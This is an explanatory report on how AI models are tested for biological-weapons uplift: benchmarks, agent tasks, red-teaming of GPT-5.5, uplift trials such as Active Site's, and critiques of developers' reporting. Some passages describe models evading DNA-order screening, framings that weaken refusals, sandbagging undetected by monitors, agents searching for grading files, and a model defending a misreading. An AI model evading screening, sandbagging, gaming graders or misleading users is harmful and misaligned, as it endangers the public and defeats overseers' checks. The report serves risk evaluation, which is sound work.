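OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench tests whether a model can work out why a lab protocol failed. According to the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), scientists with doctorates wrote out 52 protocols that they had used themselves, and significantly altered any that came from a publication. For each protocol, they wrote three questions about a mistake in carrying it out, such as poor technique for breaking up a sample, and the failure that followed. Other experts then reviewed the questions. A model cannot have memorised these protocols from the internet, and the mistakes come from people who know where the work tends to go wrong. But the model receives a tidy written account of the failure, whereas a beginner in the lab may not notice the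 detail that matters, or may describe it badly.

A question's format can greatly affect a model's score. Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) built *LABBench2*, a successor to LAB-Bench with longer protocols and no answer options, and some of its tasks require the model to find the relevant document first. Accuracy was 26% to 46% lower than on the original across the task types they compared, which suggests that part of the models' high scores on LAB-Bench came from its easier format.

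### How evaluators score an agent

An agent task tests whether a model that can answer questions about a piece of work can also do it. SecureBio's ABC-Bench has three such tasks. In one, the agent designs short pieces of DNA that a seller could make and a laboratory could join into a longer sequence. In another, it tries to design a DNA order that would get past the sellers' screening. In the third, it writes code for a laboratory robot.

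When Reflection ran the first task, the agent received a target sequence, a programming environment and up to two and a half hours. It could write code, run it, read the output and correct its work before submitting a design. A program then checked the length and number of pieces in the design, the overlaps between them, and whether they would reproduce the target exactly. An attempt had to pass all four checks.

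Reflection's own model, Beam, made three attempts at each of ten targets. Two attempts ran out of time, and Beam passed 23 of the remaining 28, or 82%. It solved every target at least once. That matters most to users who can tell a good design from a bad one and discard the failures, while the 82% pass rate matters more to a beginner who has to rely on a single attempt.

The screening task has no such clear-cut check, so Reflection had three AI models score each attempt between zero and one against a list of criteria. Beam averaged 28%, or 52% counting only its best attempt at each target. Nobody ordered DNA in either task, and Reflection cautions that a passing design might still fail with a real seller or in a real laboratory. According to Cai, SecureBio has laboratory-tested some of the protocols that agents wrote for ABC-Bench.

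### Agents that use biological design tools

Evaluators also test agents together with biological design tools. The Frontier Model Forum notes that many of these tools run from a command line and require the user to prepare input files and write scripts, which an agent can do instead. An agent might also help experts by chaining several tools and searching more designs than a person could.

SecureBio's ABLE benchmark tests this on protein redesign. Its nine tasks include planning the work, finding and preparing a file of the protein's structure, choosing a design tool, running it, and picking the best results from AlphaFold's predictions. SecureBio marks each task separately. For instance, it grades the plan against a list of necessary steps and compares the prepared file with one a person made. This shows where an agent goes wrong, but an agent can do well on the separate tasks and still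 do poorly on the whole redesign. If errors were independent, an agent that got each task right 90% of the time would get all nine right only 39% of the time.

Mueller and Donoughe (2026) reported in *2025 in Review*, SecureBio's account of its year, that agents could use protein design tools effectively but applied their knowledge inconsistently across a whole workflow. A more recent example is OpenAI's *GeneBench-Pro*, a set of 129 multi-step problems in analysing biological data, of which GPT-5.6 Sol solved 28.7%. The models often detected a warning sign in the data but continued with an analysis that it should have ruled out.

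Another OpenAI test measures what a model can add to a design tool. The model must choose among five similar proteins designed to bind to the same target, only one of which does. AlphaFold rates all five as likely binders, so its ratings alone don't identify the right one. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. OpenAI proposes 50% as the level for concern. It reasons that errors compound across the steps of a project, so a model has to be fairly reliable at each step before it makes much difference.

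Some agents can also rebuild the tools. SecureBio gave GPT-5.6 Sol scientific papers describing biological AI tools and asked it to recreate them. On average, its versions recovered 82% of the performance reported in the papers. If that holds for the more dangerous tools, withholding one gives less protection than its developer might expect. The Frontier Model Forum wants evaluations to test whether agents can rebuild tools in this way and restore abilities that the tools' makers deliberately removed.

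### Red-teaming and the assessment of GPT-5.5

SecureBio used all three kinds of test on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release. From 2 to 9 April 2026, it had access to two checkpoints (saved versions of a model in development). OpenAI had switched off its automatic filter for biological content, but the model still tended to refuse requests because of its training.

SecureBio tested the later checkpoint on four fixed-question benchmarks: the VCT, and one each on routine molecular biology, human pathogens of particular concern, and knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. The checkpoint outscored every expert on all four, except for one person who had answered only two questions on the last benchmark.

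The agent tasks were less conclusive. On ABC-Bench the model did at least as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.4, and beat the median expert, but it set no records and sometimes lost marks through small errors such as wrong indentation in a script. On ABLE it refused so often that few attempts could be judged. The refusals were also hard to score, because the model sometimes declined but then included part of the answer in a supposedly safer alternative. On one task it earned marks even though it stated a refusal in every run.

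Three SecureBio scientists with doctorates and a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours red-teaming the two checkpoints through conversation. They judged how willing the model was to help with dangerous requests and how much it knew about those subjects.

On the first point, they found that the model usually kept to general concepts and withheld practical detail, although a harmless-sounding framing could weaken its refusals. On the second, they were impressed that the later checkpoint, given the samples and aim of a study not yet published, proposed experiments that largely matched the ones the researchers had done. But it also misread a published paper and defended the misreading, which a novice might well have believed, until the expert pointed out the mistake.

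The three scientists thought the model's caution probably limited its help to novices, but that it might still help experienced people find the bottlenecks in a project and use design tools. This is an informed opinion about uplift rather than a measurement. Experts can recognise useful information inside a polite refusal, which a marking program would miss. They also know what to ask and can spot a wrong answer, so their conversations may be a poor guide to what a beginner would get from the same model.

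### Elicitation and models that recognise a test

A model's test results depend on the conditions of the test. In a process called elicitation, evaluators try to bring out the model's full ability by giving it suitable tools, instructions and time, and by removing its refusals. If they do this badly, the model looks safer than it is.

Trivial formatting problems can distort test scores. Reflection's answer template for the VCT used a dollar sign as a placeholder, and some models copied it into their answers. The marking program would have treated those answers as missing, so Reflection removed the sign before marking. Scores can also depend on how much computation a model uses. OpenAI expects GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses roughly ten times as much computation per answer as its other models, to do better on some of its biological tests.

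Refusals distort scores more seriously. Evaluators can count a refusal as a wrong answer, but this confuses unwillingness with inability. They can instead exclude refusals, but then they compare models on different questions. With refusals excluded, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored higher than GPT-5.5 on SecureBio's human pathogen questions, although it had refused more than 90% of them. The questions it did answer may have been unusually easy or hard.

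Refusals can hide what a model is able to do, and the best remedy is to test a version that has not been trained to refuse. OpenAI gave SecureBio such a version of GPT-5.6 Sol. The ordinary version refused the DNA screening task, but the version without refusals got the highest score that SecureBio had recorded and reliably found a known method that evaded one commercial screening program. SecureBio thought the method would be inconvenient for an attacker to carry out. Testing only the ordinary version would have shown that the refusals worked, but not what could happen if someone got past them.

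A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. In the worst case, it would deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could sandbag without being detected by the company's monitors, which read the model's written reasoning. This shows that a developer cannot count on catching sandbagging, but not that Astra evades monitors of its own accord, since OpenAI had pushed it to do so.

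Reflection found milder signs of test recognition in its biological agent tasks. Beam and some other models searched their environments for files that might contain the marking criteria, but found nothing useful. In the screening task, Beam often assumed that the evaluator would not check whether its pieces of DNA could be turned back into the original, and submitted designs that earned little or no credit. Its low average may therefore be partly due to a wrong assumption about the marking.

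### From a score to a judgement about danger

A low score can help rule out danger if the test covers a skill the model would need to give dangerous help and the evaluators elicited that skill well. The model might still help in other ways, such as with planning or buying equipment, so a developer needs low scores on every kind of help that could matter.

A high score shows only that the model has one of the necessary skills, and a person would still have to use its help successfully in a laboratory. The virologists can do laboratory work that no chatbot can do, even though they got about a fifth of the VCT questions right.

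Suppose evaluators initially think there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, meaning it would enable novices to make a biological weapon. How much a test result should change that estimate depends on how often dangerous models pass the test and how often harmless ones do. The figures below are invented.

| Test | Dangerous model passes | Harmless model passes | Chance of danger after a fail | Chance of danger after a pass |
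|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding, strong elicitation | 99% | 20% | 0.1% | 35% |
| Demanding, weak elicitation | 50% | 10% | 6% | 36% |
| Easy for all current models | 99% | 95% | 2% | 10% |

With strong elicitation, a model that fails the test is very unlikely to be dangerous, while a pass raises the chance to only 35%. With weak elicitation, half of the dangerous models also fail, so a model that fails is about 40 times as likely to be dangerous as one that fails under strong elicitation. If nearly every model passes, a pass barely changes the estimated chance that a model is dangerous.

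### When every model beats the experts

The last row of the table roughly describes the current state of the fixed-question benchmarks. People in the field call a benchmark saturated when models do so well that it is no longer very informative, but they use different thresholds. In 2025, Anthropic described the VCT as saturated, meaning that models scored higher than experts. Ho and Berg objected because the best score was 43.8%, far below the maximum.

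Ho and Berg's sense is the useful one for ranking models, and the VCT still separates strong models from weaker ones. The comparison with experts matters more for ruling out danger. Once a model outscores every virologist who took the test, its developer can no longer reassure people by showing that it knows less than a virologist, even if the model still gets nearly half the questions wrong.

All 13 models in Reflection's comparison scored at least 48% on the questions about dangerous human pathogens, where 31% is enough to beat the median expert. Beam scored highest, at 61%. Reflection nevertheless rated Beam's biological risk as limited, partly because four other open-weight models scored within a point of it. Reflection was thus using the benchmark to compare Beam's risk with that of its rivals rather than to check whether Beam might be dangerous.

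Models can still improve their scores on harder tests such as *LABBench2* and *GeneBench-Pro*, but the harder a test is, the less likely an attacker is to need the skill it measures. A novice who wants to copy a known virus does not have to analyse large sets of genetic data at the level of a research scientist, so a model could fail such a test and still be useful to that novice. Low scores on the hardest tests are better evidence about thresholds such as Anthropic's CB-2 and OpenAI's Critical, which concern new weapons and expert users.

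### Epoch AI's criticism

Ho and Berg reviewed the biological evaluations of eight AI companies in June 2025. They found that the most common tests were public benchmarks, which models mastered quickly and which left the real risk uncertain. They thought the VCT was much more informative than the others because it tests practical knowledge of virology, but they were sceptical of inferring uplift from any such test.

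Ho and Berg also found that outsiders knew very little about the quality of the remaining tests. For example, Anthropic had set a threshold of a fivefold improvement over a 25% baseline, or 125%, without stating the maximum score. Some secrecy is reasonable when a test concerns weapons, but they doubted that the need for secrecy explained omissions like this one.

Finally, they argued that the tests did not address the objection of the strongest sceptics, who hold that the real obstacles are physical. Written tests do not measure manual skill or access to a well-equipped laboratory.

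Ho and Berg agreed only partly with the sceptics. They noted that virologists do not seem to consider manual skill much more important than other obstacles, and that many people already have access to laboratories. They concluded that the evaluations gave no strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but that Anthropic had largely been right to take precautions with Claude Opus 4 because the evaluations could not rule this out.

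SecureBio has not really disputed the main point. Mueller and Donoughe wrote in February 2026 that how benchmark scores translate into real-world risk "remains an open question", and made the question a priority for the year. The agent tasks have become harder since Epoch AI's review, and some developers have paid for laboratory experiments with volunteers.

### Does physical work remain a barrier?

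A project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, announced in February 2026, partly tested the sceptics' claim. GPT-5 directed 36,000 automated experiments to find a cheaper way of making a protein with the working parts of cells instead of living cells. GPT-5 chose the mixtures, robots in Ginkgo's laboratory made them and measured how much protein each produced, and GPT-5 used the measurements to plan the next round. The project cut the cost of making the protein by about 40%.

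The model did not need a skilled person to carry out each experiment, which suggests that AI systems can do more than give advice about laboratory work. This also makes the part of OpenAI's Critical threshold that concerns connected laboratory equipment seem less remote than when models could only write text.

People still chose the goal, prepared and handled the ingredients, and improved the procedures that the robots followed. The task also suited automation unusually well, because each experiment meant mixing small amounts of liquid and taking a measurement, and a failure cost very little. Growing a virus, by contrast, involves keeping cells alive and free of contamination for days, and an attacker could not expect thousands of cheap attempts.

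The robots belonged to a company that knew what the experiments were for. A novice working alone would have to build an automated laboratory or persuade a company to run the experiments without recognising their purpose. Automation can therefore replace some of the skill that Aum Shinrikyo's scientist lacked, but only for people who have access to the machines. For everyone else, the risk still depends on how well an ordinary person can follow a chatbot's instructions at a laboratory bench.

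## Trials with human participants

An uplift trial compares people who use an AI model with people who do the same task without one. It is the closest researchers can safely come to measuring uplift, because it tests the user and the model together. Few trials have had beginners work in a real biology laboratory, and the largest of these found no significant benefit from AI.

### How an uplift trial works

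Researchers decide at random who gets the model. If volunteers chose for themselves, the more technically minded might pick it, and they might have done better even without it. With random assignment, such differences between the groups arise only by chance, which researchers can account for statistically.

The control group works without the model but can use the internet, as the definition of uplift requires. This has become harder to arrange because search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results, and researchers have to block those as well as chatbots. They may also block email and messaging so that participants can't ask an expert.

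The task is a harmless stand-in for the dangerous one and calls for similar skills. How far the result applies to weapons depends on how good the stand-in is, which is a matter of judgement. The task also has to be the right difficulty. If nearly everyone in the control group succeeds, the model can't raise the success rate much, and if hardly anyone succeeds in either group, there are too few successes to compare.

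Researchers choose a primary endpoint, the result that will count most, before they see any data. A long trial produces many measurements, and some will look impressive by luck. If a model made no difference and researchers ran 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64%. Naming the endpoint in advance stops researchers from choosing the most striking comparison afterwards. The people who judge participants' work should also not know which group produced it, although participants always know whether they are using a chatbot.

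### Trials of attack planning

RAND and OpenAI published the first well-known trials in early 2024, and neither involved laboratory work. RAND had small teams plan a biological attack, some with a chatbot and some with only the internet, and found no significant difference in how viable the plans were. The chatbots were public versions, which sometimes refused to help.

OpenAI gave 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students written tasks about creating a biological threat, and let half of the participants use a version of GPT-4 with weaker refusals. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, biologists with the model scored an average of 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant. The models in both trials are now several generations old.

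By 2025 the gains were larger. Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had novices draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon, the trial that produced the model's uplift ratio of 2.53. The internet group's plans scored 25% on average, so those written with Opus 4 must have averaged about 63%. Each group had at most ten people, so a few unusually good or bad planners could have changed the ratio substantially.

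The ratio also compares scores rather than chances of success. A plan can earn marks for many sound parts and still contain one mistake that would ruin it. Anthropic said that in an earlier trial, even the best plan written with Claude contained mistakes that would make it fail in the real world. If every plan in both groups has such a mistake, one group can score 2.5 times as high as the other even though no plan in either would succeed.

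### A pilot at Los Alamos

For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) ran a hands-on laboratory trial with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. None had experience of laboratory biology. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five could use only the internet. Each had to put a gene into harmless bacteria and get the bacteria to make a protein from it, which took about three days.

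Three of the five people with o1 succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. This is weak evidence that o1 helped, because even if it made no difference to who succeeded, random assignment would have put at least three of the four successful people in the o1 group 26% of the time.

Second attempts narrowed the gap. Romero-Severson and colleagues report final totals of four out of five with o1 and three out of five without it, although their own account of the attempts adds up to only two without it. Experts also briefly helped anyone who got stuck, which makes it harder to isolate the model's contribution.

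The researchers learned more from watching people work. In preparatory sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak often told volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none. Written answers from o1 seemed to solve that problem, but some were so long that they slowed people down.

Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that studies like theirs should record in detail how people use a model at each step and should not aim for statistical significance, because volunteers vary too much and success is too hard to measure. That is sensible advice for a trial of ten people, but measuring how much a model raises the rate of success requires much larger groups.

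### The Active Site trial

The largest laboratory trial so far had 153 participants. Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran it from June to August 2025. Its funders included the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, which supports work on biosecurity. Each had a representative on the advisory board, and the organisers consulted both on parts of the design, but neither had authority over it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

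Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Everyone took safety training and a four-hour lesson in using chatbots. The organisers then assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The AI group could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the automatic safety filters switched off.

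Participants worked four hours a day for eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They received goals but no protocols, and no one taught them how to use the equipment. They had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

The five tasks together resembled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but used only harmless materials. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that does not cause disease. The other two were measuring small volumes of liquid accurately and measuring an amount of RNA. The primary endpoint was success at all three core tasks.

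Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) reached it, against five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%).

After the work ended, the organisers lowered the pass mark for producing the virus. They also replaced the statistical test they had originally registered with one better suited to small numbers. They made both changes before learning who was in which group, so they could not have chosen the changes to favour either group.

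### What four successes against five can show

The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the internet group's rate, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Given the internet group's rate of 6.6%, the rate with AI could plausibly lie anywhere between 1.6% and 17%, so the models might have cut the chance of success by about three quarters or multiplied it by about two and a half.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also says that one or two lucky participants could change the result. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to 1.18. The AI group would have needed 13 successes instead of four for the trial's own test to show a significant benefit.

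Based on pilot work, the organisers had expected more people to succeed at all three tasks: 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group. With about 75 people per group, the trial would have had a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large. In a companion survey, subject experts and practised forecasters predicted 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group, or about 21 people in the AI group.

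A standard approximation shows how many people a trial needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between success rates p0 and p1, with a two-sided test at the 5% level, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p0(1 − p0) + p1(1 − p1)] / (p1 − p0)²

people. If p0 is 6.6% and the model doubles it to 13.2%, the top of the fraction is 0.176 and the bottom is 0.00433, so n is about 320. The table gives the results for other increases.

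| True effect of the model | Success rate with the model | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 9.2% | about 1,640 |
| 2 times | 13.2% | about 320 |
| 3 times | 19.7% | about 100 |
| 5 times | 32.9% | about 32 |

Active Site used a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit and so needs fewer participants. Detecting a doubling would still take about 250 people per group, more than three times as many as the trial had. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 12.3%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (a rise to 17.4%).

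The result is good evidence against the large effect that the organisers and forecasters expected. The models of mid-2025 probably did not raise novices' success on these three tasks by much more than 2.6 times, but they could have doubled it, left it unchanged or reduced it.

### Signs of a smaller benefit

The AI group did better on several other measures. In cell culture, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates was just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). It was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, but cell culture was one of several secondary outcomes, and the organisers did not correct for testing multiple outcomes.

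They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of these steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the control group reached that step. These 21 comparisons are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so they are weaker evidence than the number implies. Still, the result suggests that the models helped people start the tasks and get further, even if few finished.

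Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model to make more use of the data. The model estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 (the upper limit matches the primary endpoint's by coincidence). It estimated that AI made completing all three core tasks 1.32 times as likely. These are reasonable best guesses, but the researchers decided on this analysis after seeing how few people finished, and the table above suggests that confirming an effect of this size on the full sequence would take more than 3,000 people.

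The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real attempt. Participants did not have to obtain the materials or set up a laboratory, and they did each task separately instead of building on the previous one. But they had at most 156 hours, much less time than a determined attacker could take, and they could not study at home or ask anyone for help.

One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, said that the result surprised most experts and led several people to lower their estimates of risk somewhat. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates moved closer together once they saw the result and one another's forecasts. The forecasters thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift in laboratory success, a human-caused outbreak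 would be only about twice as likely.

### Larger gains on written and coding tasks

Novices using many of the same AI models did much better on work they could complete at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 people on eight sets of biology problems. Ten participants with no scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one long coding or design task each, with or without AI.

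Overall, people with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people without it, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. They also beat experts without AI on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. Novices with AI scored 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test and expert virologists scored 22%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while Zhang and colleagues say their participants had ample time.

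Novices' accuracy was low even with AI. A critical blog post, *Novice Uplift?*, puts it at 17% on average, compared with 5% without AI. These rounded figures give a ratio of 3.4, so the published ratio of 4.16 presumably involves some statistical adjustment.

The study has other weaknesses. With only ten participants, it provides a narrow basis for conclusions about novices in general, and some participants had experience testing language models. A few also found questions from two of the public benchmarks online, although the researchers asked them not to look at the answers.

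The models often did better alone than the novices who used them. OpenAI's o3, which participants could use, scored 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test by itself, while the novices scored 28%. Many participants must have failed to ask for the model's best answer or rejected it when they got it.

### Why the two kinds of result differ

| Trial | People | Task | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
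|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic planning trial (2025) | 8 to 10 per group | Written plan (average score) | about 63% | 25% | 2.53 |
| Los Alamos pilot (2025) | 5 and 5 | Making a protein in bacteria, first attempt | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| Active Site trial (2026) | 77 and 76 | Three core laboratory tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Computer-based study (2026) | 57 in all | Written and coding tasks (accuracy) | about 17% | about 5% | 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |

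The intervals for the two 2026 studies are close but do not overlap, so luck cannot easily explain the whole gap between their results. Newer models cannot easily explain it either, because both studies used models from about the middle of 2025. Differences between the tasks probably explain most of the gap.

A user can hand in a model's answer to a written test unchanged, but someone has to carry out its laboratory instructions, often with equipment the model cannot see. A beginner also has to describe any problem to the model. Models can analyze photographs of an experiment, but 40% of participants in the AI group of the Active Site trial never uploaded one.

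Mistakes also do more damage in a laboratory than in a written test, because a wrong choice of material can waste several days of an eight-week trial, while a wrong answer loses only the marks for one question. The primary endpoint also required success at all three core tasks, so someone who did well at two was counted as failing. When Hong and colleagues looked at progress through individual steps instead, the laboratory results were closer to the written ones, though the benefit was still modest.

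There is only weak evidence that practice with chatbots helped. People in the AI group who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. METR nevertheless warns that such trials may underestimate what a model makes possible, because users can take a long time to learn to use it well and other companies may later build useful tools on top of it.

### Missing skill or wrong advice

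One explanation for the Active Site result is that the beginners lacked tacit knowledge. Another is that the chatbots gave them bad advice. The difference matters because newer models may give better advice, but written advice of any quality may do little for people without hands-on training.

In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) report an analysis by SecureBio and RAND of participants' conversations with the models. They found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, and concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. In one example, a model from mid-2025 recommended the wrong pieces of DNA and the wrong method for joining them, while a 2026 model got both right. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

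The results of the individual tasks also point to bad advice rather than poor hand skill. More than half of the internet group managed cell culture, and AI seemed to help most with that task. Cell culture depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, so it should have been especially hard if hand skill had been the main obstacle.

Assembling DNA depends more on choosing the right pieces and materials before the bench work begins. Hong and colleagues found that the models often suggested the wrong ones. People with AI first requested materials sooner than the internet group but were about as likely to request the right ones. Completing the DNA assembly was the only one of the 22 steps at which the AI group did no better.

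Wrong advice from chatbots may explain why AI did not help, but it cannot fully explain why the work was so difficult. The internet group had no chatbots, and 71 of its 76 members still failed to complete the core tasks. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any other resource, including any single AI model, which suggests that they needed to see the work done. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to see the models as less helpful.

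The two explanations overlap, because an experienced biologist would have spotted many of the errors and asked again, while a beginner often cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. More accurate models would reduce this disadvantage, but they would help less with mistakes at the bench, such as contaminating the cells.

SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that people rely too much on the skill barrier, because the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The Active Site trial gives this some support, since five of the 76 beginners who worked without AI completed all three core tasks in eight weeks. But the other 71 did not, even with a fully equipped laboratory and no need for secrecy, so inexperience still stops most people, at least for a while.

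The transcripts make the null result less reassuring than it first appeared. The models failed to help partly because they were often wrong, and by 2026 their successors were wrong less often. Novices might still fail with the newer models, because they would have to ask the right questions and carry out the instructions. No published laboratory trial appears to have given novices a 2026 model.

### Models change faster than trials

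Participants in the AI group used models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The organisers added newer models as developers released them, so the group had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks of the trial and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last few days. The results came out in February 2026, six months after the trial ended.

The trial cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for more than a year, according to METR. The METR post suggests that a shortage of capable staff is a bigger obstacle to further trials than money, since developing a good benchmark can cost as much. Later trials should be quicker to set up because the tasks and procedures already exist. But even a fast trial takes many weeks, and a developer often has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release.

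The METR post therefore proposes laboratory trials about twice a year, each covering several models. Between trials, developers would test every release with benchmarks and use the latest trial to interpret the scores. If a trial showed that a model gave more help than its developer had thought, the developer could tighten the safeguards. This works only if the risk is tolerable in the meantime and the developer still controls the model.

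Checking newer models' advice against the errors in old trial transcripts is cheaper than running new trials. It can show that a known mistake has disappeared, but not what a beginner would have done with the right answer or where they would have got stuck next.

### Skilled users

Nearly all of this evidence concerns beginners. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, notes that uplift may depend on how much the user already knows, and that experts might use AI to work in neighbouring fields. A trained biologist can also recognise bad advice and carry out good advice, both of which novices in the Active Site trial struggled to do.

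The few trials with skilled users have assessed written work. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, biologists with doctorates may have gained more from AI than students did. Anthropic later reported that biologists with doctorates who used Claude Opus 4.5 to plan the reconstruction of a virus scored 1.97 times as high as those with only the internet. In a similar 2026 trial, biologists with an AI model averaged 0.64 out of 1, against 0.37 without it, but even the best plans were not fully workable. No published trial appears to have compared experienced biologists with and without AI in a laboratory.

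Sample size need not be an obstacle to a trial with laboratory biologists. By the formula above, a trial would need only about 80 people per group to detect the rise in success rate from 20% to 40% that Righetti assumed for them, compared with 320 to detect a doubling from 6.6%. The number is lower because success is more common and the difference in percentage points is larger.

Recruiting 160 working biologists for several weeks, however, would be much harder than recruiting students. Choosing a task would also be harder. Most of the control group will succeed at a routine task, while new research requires judges to decide what counts as success, because nobody knows the right answer in advance. Research that resembles developing a new weapon would also need much stricter oversight than growing harmless cells.

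## Whether published results support the developers' conclusions

Laboratory trials are slow and rare, so developers releasing a model usually have to base their claims about its biological risk on benchmarks, agent tasks and red-teaming. They publish the results in a system card and state whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, but readers need more than the scores to check that conclusion.

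Suppose a developer reports that its model scored 60% on a virology benchmark and concludes that the model is below the threshold. The conclusion follows only if there is reason to think that a model with that score could not give the dangerous help in question. The developer also needs to choose a cutoff before the test, a score at which it would stop calling the model safe. Otherwise, it can set the cutoff just above whatever the model scored. Many reports give neither the reason nor the cutoff, so readers can't tell whether the conclusion follows.

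Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, criticized OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). One of his examples is OpenAI's April 2025 report on o3. OpenAI wrote that several of its biology tests showed its models to be "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices make known biological threats, a capability that would have put them at its High level. It published results from four tests of knowledge and troubleshooting. On one, o3 did so well that OpenAI thought the test was close to saturation. On the other three, o3 matched or clearly beat human experts. OpenAI nevertheless placed o3 below High. It did not explain how these results led to that conclusion, how it thought the scores related to o3's ability to help novices, or what result would have changed its mind.

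Stein-Perlman thought the results seemed to point to dangerous capabilities. That may go too far, since high scores on written tests don't establish uplift. But he was right that the results could not rule out danger, so OpenAI needed other evidence to put o3 below High. A commenter on his post defended demanding standards, arguing that benchmarks don't test long-term memory or learning on the job. A developer could make that argument, but would still have to say how much better a model must perform for it to no longer hold.

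In its report on Claude 4, Anthropic said that Sonnet 4 was below the company's threshold and repeatedly observed that it was less capable than Opus 4, which had been given stronger safeguards. But Sonnet 4 could be less capable than Opus 4 and still be above the threshold. Anthropic had also written of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, that the LAB-Bench test was saturated and could no longer rule anything out, but it did not mention this in the Claude 4 report.

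Stein-Perlman doubted that better reports would change much, because he did not expect test results to affect companies' decisions. He seems too pessimistic, since Anthropic attributes its precautions with Opus 4 to improved test performance.

### The STREAM standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), turned complaints of this kind into a checklist of 28 items, in six groups, that a developer should report about its chemical and biological benchmarks. The eight authors, most of whom worked at GovAI, METR, SecureBio or Stanford University, consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. The checklist does not cover red-teaming or uplift trials.

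In the group on threat relevance, developers are asked to name the danger a test bears on, state what scores would count as evidence for or against it, and give a sample question. In an invented example, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert troubleshooting ability. A higher score would be only weak evidence of that ability, because the test is easier than the real work. With this information, readers can interpret the score the developer reports.

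The criteria on test construction and grading cover the number and format of the questions, who wrote the answers and who marked them. A multiple-choice format can make a test much easier, and an AI marker may give higher marks to models from its own family. The criteria on elicitation cover which version of the model the developer tested and whether its safeguards were on, since a model may score low only because it refused to answer.

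On model performance, STREAM recommends reporting average or best scores, the number of runs and the margin of error, so that readers can judge whether chance explains a difference in scores. It also recommends reporting a baseline, because a score on the Virology Capabilities Test is hard to interpret without knowing how virologists scored.

The group on interpretation most directly addresses Stein-Perlman's complaint. It calls for a developer to explain how the evidence supports its conclusion and what evidence would have reversed it. It also calls for the developer to report its predictions about the next models, how long staff had to study the results before release, and any notable disagreement among staff.

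A developer earns one point for meeting a criterion and half a point for partly meeting it. The points measure only the quality of reporting. A developer could run poor tests or draw the wrong conclusion and still meet all 28 criteria, but outsiders would then have enough information to notice.

### Three reports from spring 2025

Three of the people who wrote STREAM used it to grade the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and published the grades in October 2025 in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* Of the 23 criteria in their tally, 16 were at least partly met in at least one report, and eight were fully met. But the best-documented single test in the Claude 4 report met 11 of 23 applicable criteria at least in part, and the best-documented one in the Gemini report met 5 of 19.

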